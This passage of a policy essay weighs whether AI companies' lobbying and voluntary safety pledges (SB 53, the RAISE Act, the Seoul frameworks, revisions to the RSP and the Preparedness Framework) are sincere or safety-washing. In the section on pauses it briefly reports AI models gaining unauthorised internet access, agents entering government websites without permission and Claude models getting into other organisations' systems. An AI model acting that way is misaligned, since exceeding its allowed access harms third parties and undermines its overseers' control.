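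Meta cannot shut down copies of its published models that other people run. In June 2024 legislators limited the shutdown duty in SB 1047 to models still under the developer's control. Meta kept objecting and had a reason to, because it might still have been liable for what others did with its models. SB 53 has no such liability, and Meta praised it, so Meta's opposition did fall once the objection no longer applied. But the praise came only after the legislature had passed the bill, when opposing it was nearly useless, much as Schlotterbeck changed his argument after the 1964 election. Meta's behaviour therefore fits both safety-washing and a sincere preference for flexible rules. OpenAI's praise for the RAISE Act has the same weakness as evidence.

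Google had told Wiener that parts of SB 1047 were technically unfeasible and would punish developers who had acted responsibly. SB 53 left out most of the duties Google had objected to. Google could have supported the new bill with little downside, and its silence suggests that feasibility was not its only concern. Its best defence is that it also wanted a federal law, and that a company has no obligation to campaign for every bill it finds acceptable.

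Microsoft has left the fewest public positions to compare. The federal licensing system it proposed in 2023 would be far stricter than anything in the RAISE Act. Yet Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Microsoft, opposed the RAISE Act, and the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. It is consistent to want one federal licence and no state laws, but the moratorium included no licence, so passing it would have left the country with neither. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea of banning state regulation that same month, so opinion within the company was evidently divided.

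*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that four measures recur in American state bills and international rules for frontier developers. They include writing a safety framework, publishing it and assessing a model's risks. A developer that already does these things under European law can't easily claim that they are unworkable in New York, though it can still object to the penalties or to filing the same report twice.

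### What companies tell different audiences

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In June, Time magazine published a document, obtained under freedom of information rules, that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself high-risk, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also objected to an amendment to the EU's AI Act that could have put systems like ChatGPT in the high-risk category.

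Altman's public and private messages look contradictory, but OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It wrote the document before ChatGPT existed, and it said that European officials had asked for its views. Someone can also believe both that regulators should license extremely capable models and that ordinary text generators don't belong in the same category as software that screens job applicants. The document is therefore weak evidence of deception, but it does show that OpenAI argued for a lighter rule when faced with a particular one that would apply to its own products.

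Altman's later testimony is harder to reconcile with his call for licences. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about China or the competence of regulators, but the politics had also changed. In 2023 many senators seemed eager to regulate, and by 2025 the White House and the leaders of Congress opposed it. Broockman's method would predict this reversal from a company that supports regulation mainly when it expects some to pass.

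Governments can also support weaker rules behind closed doors. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied their governments for this. The three governments accepted binding rules for many uses of AI. But the exemption would have benefited the companies they hoped would compete with American ones, which suggests that industrial policy was at least part of their motive.

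Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared public and less public statements on a larger scale. In the European consultations on the AI Act, 348 organisations answered survey questions about their concerns and also submitted a text. The researchers used a language model to score each text from 0 to 5 for concern about AI. Business associations expressed about one point more concern in their texts than in the survey, while the gap was smaller or reversed for public authorities and several other groups.

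A gap between the safety concern in the texts and in the survey answers would fit safety-washing, but it is weak evidence for it. The texts' scores for safety concern had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03), probably because people can write about a risk at length without worrying about it. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the gap as a measure of strategic intent.

Trade associations let a company oppose a bill without signing a letter itself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act, as did the AI Alliance, which also represents Meta. Swenson's objection applies here because a member may have lost the argument inside the association. That member can still publish its own letter or say that the association does not speak for it on the bill. Horvitz, a scientist at Microsoft, disagreed in public, but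 his opinion does not commit the company.

### Money for the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta created two committees, one for California and one for other states, and put tens of millions of dollars into each. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

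The size of these donations shows that the donors cared about the outcome, but not why. Someone who sincerely believes that state laws will do harm has as much reason to give as someone protecting profits. The choice of targets is better evidence of their motives. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. A month later OpenAI welcomed the act.

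Brockman gave his own money, and Hochul changed the act between the two events, so OpenAI could sincerely have preferred the final version. Leading the Future says it wants a national AI framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. If so, it should be willing to support candidates who would pass a national law with real duties. If it also spent against sponsors of federal safety bills, that would suggest its donors object to the duties.

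Meta set up a California political committee to support candidates who favour light regulation of technology about a month before it praised SB 53. Both actions could be sincere if Meta considered SB 53 light enough and feared that stricter laws might follow. But legislators whose elections Meta may spend money on will probably learn more about its position from the committee than from the praise.

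### Federal bills up to December 2026

A federal law would meet the objection that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all made to state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also displace state laws on model development for three years. AI safety advocates, labour groups and other civil society groups criticised the displacement of state laws, so opposing a safety bill does not always show indifference to safety.

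Senators negotiated a stricter text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

Both drafts combine new duties with preemption, so a company that supports either one may want the duties or may accept them only to get rid of state laws. Its reaction when negotiators change one part can help show which. A company that wants oversight should keep supporting the draft if the preemption becomes narrower, and should object if the duties disappear. OpenAI's June blueprint would displace state laws only once a federal framework is in place, which commits the company to objecting if the duties disappear.

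The same reasoning applies to President Trump. He has tried to stop states from regulating AI and also opposes federal safety legislation, so his argument against a patchwork of state laws leads to no law at all.

Neither draft became law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate talks had also stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

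On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The procedure reveals only one opponent's position. A senator who disliked the bill could stay silent and let Cruz take the blame, and one who praised it risked nothing if an objection was certain.

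Six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House on the same day. Each company's statements to senators about Warner's bill that week would be better evidence of its motives than its signature. Federal lobbying reports offer limited help because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not the side it took.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline of a law on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main elements as compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. The outline would also let the government block training runs or releases. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

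Several companies' statements around that date differ, although VandeHei and Allen present them as a joint plea for regulation. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to humans, with developers proving their safeguards before each new level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of these statements supports Amodei's list. In September, Altman had agreed with an earlier essay by Amodei within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported its direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest laboratories as endorsing slower development, which is much less specific than endorsing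 a bill.

Broockman's first reason does not explain Amodei's outline well, because the NAM backed the weakest plan that might satisfy Congress, whereas Amodei asked for more than Congress seemed likely to pass. But a company risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. Support is the best evidence of what a company wants when the outcome is uncertain and the company could help defeat the bill but doesn't. SB 53 came closer to meeting these conditions in early September 2025 than any federal bill has.

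### When support for binding rules may be strategic

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report his argument that the plan would create fixed costs large laboratories can absorb, but would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Some people who want regulation share part of this concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

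The charge is that the rules would help large companies and that Anthropic wants them for this reason. The first claim, about effects, can be true without the second, about motive. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Predation through Regulation* (1987) that American workplace safety and environmental rules gave some firms an advantage that could outweigh the cost of complying, because the rules hurt their rivals more. Those rules still protected workers and the environment.

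Whether Amodei's rules would have this effect depends on who has to follow them. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. However, the start-up would be exempt under the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework. The charge is stronger for a challenger with $600 million in revenue, which would be just above the revenue threshold and pay over 3%. It would also be stronger if legislators extended the rules to small models, which some safety advocates want because people can download and alter these models.

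Smaller companies have complained even about legislation that exempted them. In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator sent a letter against SB 1047 signed by more than a hundred start-ups, few of which would have trained a $100 million model. Their concern was reasonable, because they built products on free models from large developers such as Meta and feared that the bill would end those releases. Still, complaints about capture can be as self-interested as support for regulation, and Sacks is a technology investor. If legislators protect small firms and open releases and the complaints continue unchanged, the burden on small firms was probably not the main objection.

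Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act counts against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals had no reason to complain that the fines might hurt them. But Anthropic gave up little by complaining, and lower fines benefited it too. Better evidence would be support for provisions that help competitors and do nothing for Anthropic, such as free government testing for small developers, or a rule that keeps large companies off the regulator's board. A company seeking capture should oppose such provisions and want exemptions for models already on the market, since the established companies own most of them.

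Another test is whether a company accepts a restriction before its rivals have to. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A delay that applies to one company helps its competitors, so a company that supports rules only to hold competitors back would be unlikely to choose one. But Anthropic might have had other reasons for the delay, such as a shortage of computing power, and six weeks is short.

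The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to interpret. If every developer has to wait equally long between models, a leader that is four months ahead stays about four months ahead, and it no longer has to fear that a rival will overtake it by skipping tests. This would suit Anthropic now. If the wait applied only to models more capable than any already on the market, it would mostly delay the leader, and rivals could catch up. Anthropic's preference between these two versions would be evidence about its motives.

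A change in a company's competitive position can also help reveal its motives. Altman called for licences when OpenAI was far ahead and rejected them two years later, when it had more competition. This fits the theory that leaders like regulation because it protects them, though the change in Washington explains it equally well. Musk supported SB 1047 when his company xAI was well behind OpenAI. That does not fit the theory, but a company that is behind may hope a law will slow its rivals. If Anthropic loses its lead and continues to support the same rules, regulatory capture will become a less likely explanation.

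Anthropic's sale of shares, which Karpf mentions, should provide one more comparison. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. A misleading prospectus therefore carries more legal risk than a misleading essay or letter to a senator. If Anthropic warns investors that compulsory testing and government power to block releases could seriously reduce its revenue, its support for those rules will look more sincere. If it tells them that regulation will strengthen its position against competitors, Sacks will have better evidence than he has now.

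## Whether signatories keep pledges that no one enforces

A company that opposes a law because it prefers flexible rules has usually adopted some already, in the pledges it signed and the safety framework it published. If it believes these reduce harm better than a statute would, it should keep them even when that delays a product or costs money. A company that only wanted the credit would keep the easy promises and let the demanding ones lapse.

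Breaking an easy promise is therefore better evidence of a company's motive than keeping one, which is only weak evidence. A sincere company may abandon a demanding promise because it misjudged how hard it would be to keep, but it has few excuses for failing to publish a document.

### Sixteen companies and the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

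Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

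The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they score Palantir at 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, 34%, and red-teaming averaged 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

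These scores can be too low, because the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company may protect its model weights well but say nothing about it, because describing the defences could help a thief, so a zero for weight security is weak evidence that the company broke its promise.

The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company also earns the same point whether it changed its behaviour after signing or had been doing the same thing for years.

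The scores are more useful for measuring how far each company lets outsiders check its pledge. Anthropic, for instance, has a web page that lists its commitments next to what it has done about them. Such a page takes little work, so a company that asks the public to trust voluntary commitments has no good reason not to publish one.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

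It is easy to check whether a company has published a document. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provisions of all 12 would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to immature science.

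These scores measure only what companies promise, but the wording of those promises limits what anyone can later check. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, covering more than their frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026, drawn from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

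| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds.

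The institute is not a neutral judge, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one rewards companies for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a call it organised to prohibit superintelligence. Disagreeing with the institute therefore lowers a company's score. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

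Mistral's grade is the most relevant to motive. The company lobbied for codes of conduct instead of binding rules in 2023 and signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but in July 2026 the index was still recommending that it publish a full safety framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safeguards. That may explain some low marks, but open-weight developers can still publish a framework, as Meta did. Cost isn't a good excuse either, because Cohere, another fairly small developer, published one. Mistral may think its models are not capable enough to need a framework, but it could say so in a page or two. Mistral argued for voluntary rules and then neglected one of the easiest to follow, which gives outsiders good reason to doubt that it preferred them on principle.

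Z.ai, which signed at Seoul under the name Zhipu, had not published a framework either. The institute's reviewers thought the company deferred to Chinese regulation instead of making its own policies.

### How the pledges to pause changed

Anthropic made the best-known pledge to pause in its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

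Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. It promises no delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

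Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do, but it withdrew its promise of stronger security for future models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His criticism goes too far as a description of Anthropic's current protections but applies better to its future models.

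When OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because under the 2023 framework OpenAI rated models by the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could already count as medium. Under the new framework, it rates models by what they can do and then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The clause about rivals did loosen the rules, though OpenAI said that before using it, the company would confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

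Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies have such clauses, their standards can fall together. One developer might lower its safeguards because a second has done so, and a third might then cite them both.

### When is a revision bad faith?

The main advantage of flexible rules is that people can revise them as they learn more, so revising a pledge isn't necessarily breaking it. But a pledge hardly binds a company that can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes expensive. Five questions help distinguish an honest revision from an evasion.

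**Did the company give notice?** A company that announces a change to its pledge before it takes effect gives staff and outsiders time to object. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish each new version and record the differences, but it may do so on the day the version takes effect. Stelling and colleagues note that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy or weakened it.

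**Are the stated reasons specific and new?** Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the third version gives three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cites a RAND report that calls the strictest security level "currently not possible". The reasons are specific, but the third was not new. Anthropic acknowledges that in 2023 it expected to need help with the later thresholds and hoped governments would provide it.

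If a company revises its rules because it has learned something, some of the revisions should make the rules stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, but it also extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six. A company whose revisions all loosen its rules deserves more suspicion, although its first promises may have been too ambitious.

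**How close was the change to a launch?** On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but reaching this conclusion a week before having to meet the requirement invites doubt. The timing could be innocent, because engineers often discover that a rule is impractical when they try to apply it. A company could remove much of the doubt by applying looser rules only to models whose training has not yet begun.

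**Did the company replace the pledge with something that addresses the same danger?** When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it promised a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. These let outsiders see more, but a report doesn't prevent harm as a pause might. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed significant information from the public report.

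The table applies the questions to three revisions:

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published the new text and an explanation | Published with an entry in the change log | Published on the day it took effect, with a long explanation |
| Main reason | Clearer thresholds; a rival might release a dangerous model first | Insider theft adds little to the risk | One company can't contain the risk alone |
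| Direction | Looser where rivals are careless | Looser | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| Timing | A day before its o3 and o4-mini models | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Weeks before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Substitute | A public announcement before using the clause | None | Risk reports and public goals |

OpenAI's timing looks bad, but the company judged that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached its "High" threshold, so it did not need the looser rules to release them. The May 2025 revision is the hardest to defend on these tests, though it was the narrowest. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up much more, but it explained the change openly and offered something in return.

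In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments with the February revision. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They reason that Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and that an honest weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would not follow. However, they also think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. If so, the company benefited for more than two years from a reputation that the text did not fully support.

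A company may also revise its pledges out of legal caution, since California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's revision, because the company keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

A company that drops a pledge because its rivals won't match it has given an argument for a law that binds the rivals too. Williams and Freund made this point in early 2026, when they thought Anthropic was doing too little to promote regulation. Anthropic has since proposed such a law, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let a careless rival release its model. If a company cites careless rivals when it loosens its framework, then opposes every rule that would restrain them, it probably isn't loosening the framework out of worry about those rivals.

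### Pauses that no law ordered

OpenAI gave up the most through voluntary restraint in 2026. In August, the company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company also estimated that new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

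The company gave two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI was therefore applying a rule it had written for itself, at some disadvantage to itself.

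OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September OpenAI announced a delay to a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

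A sincere company would act this way, but a self-interested one might too. OpenAI's agents had already accessed government websites without permission, and another incident could have led to lawsuits. Businesses are also unlikely to want a model that ignores limits on what it may do. And the government might have stepped in, as it had in June, when the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

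OpenAI may also have wanted publicity, since the news about GPT-6.1 came the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing. It is also hard to estimate how much OpenAI lost. Smaller training runs continued, the paused runs may have freed computing power for other work, and the loss from a delayed model depends on how soon the company can sell a better one.

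OpenAI also acted late, and a framework is more valuable if it prevents the first incident. The company paused after its systems had failed, and it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools.

Even so, the pauses count in OpenAI's favour. According to the index, OpenAI and Anthropic had each endorsed a slowdown earlier in the year, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. OpenAI then paused some of its training without waiting for anyone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim is hard to reconcile with the four cases Anthropic has reported of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems.

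A company can act cautiously even after weakening its written commitments. OpenAI loosened its framework in 2025 but paused for two weeks in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in April it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI's pause was short, though, and neither company has yet had to choose between following its framework and keeping its position in the market.

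OpenAI has since raised its own standard. On the day it delayed GPT-6.1, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it had introduced such documentation, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. If OpenAI keeps these rules when a rival is about to overtake it, that will be better evidence of its commitment than a pause that followed an embarrassing incident.

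### Keeping a promise that required little

A company that keeps every pledge may only have promised what it was going to do anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They held that states mostly obey treaties without much enforcement because many treaties require so little. Other scholars had observed the same compliance and concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishment to hold.

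Suppose two developers each promise to have outsiders test ten models. Before the pledge, the first had planned to have nine tested, and the second had planned on two. The first ends up having all ten tested and the second has seven. The second kept only 70% of its promise, while the first kept all of it, but the pledge produced five extra tests at the second company and one at the first.

The White House scores show a similar pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to advertise them. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a government-run consortium. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies scored well partly because their models produced neither. Scores were lowest for security and outside scrutiny, where compliance is more expensive or harder to show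 in public.

The same argument is a reason not to judge companies only by the promises they break. Anthropic retreated from an ambitious pledge, which a company that never promised to pause could not do. If critics punish every retreat and ignore empty frameworks, companies will learn to promise less.

### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry had a similar programme long before AI companies did. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution. Every member had to take part, but the association did not penalise members that fell short.

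Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance faster than other companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same industry.

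Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by other companies.

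Neither study shows that the members were insincere. A manager may have believed in the codes but lacked the money or authority to apply them. But the results suggest that a promise without penalties does not reliably change an industry's conduct, even under strong public pressure.

Responsible Care also shows why a comparison group matters. Toxic releases were falling at many American plants in those years, so members could truthfully report progress that had little to do with the programme. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they couldn't make this comparison for AI. A rough comparison is possible with the 2026 index. Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did, although the four highest scorers had all signed. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and signing itself counts towards the score. A better test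 would need something like the register of toxic releases, in which every developer, signatory or not, had to report incidents.
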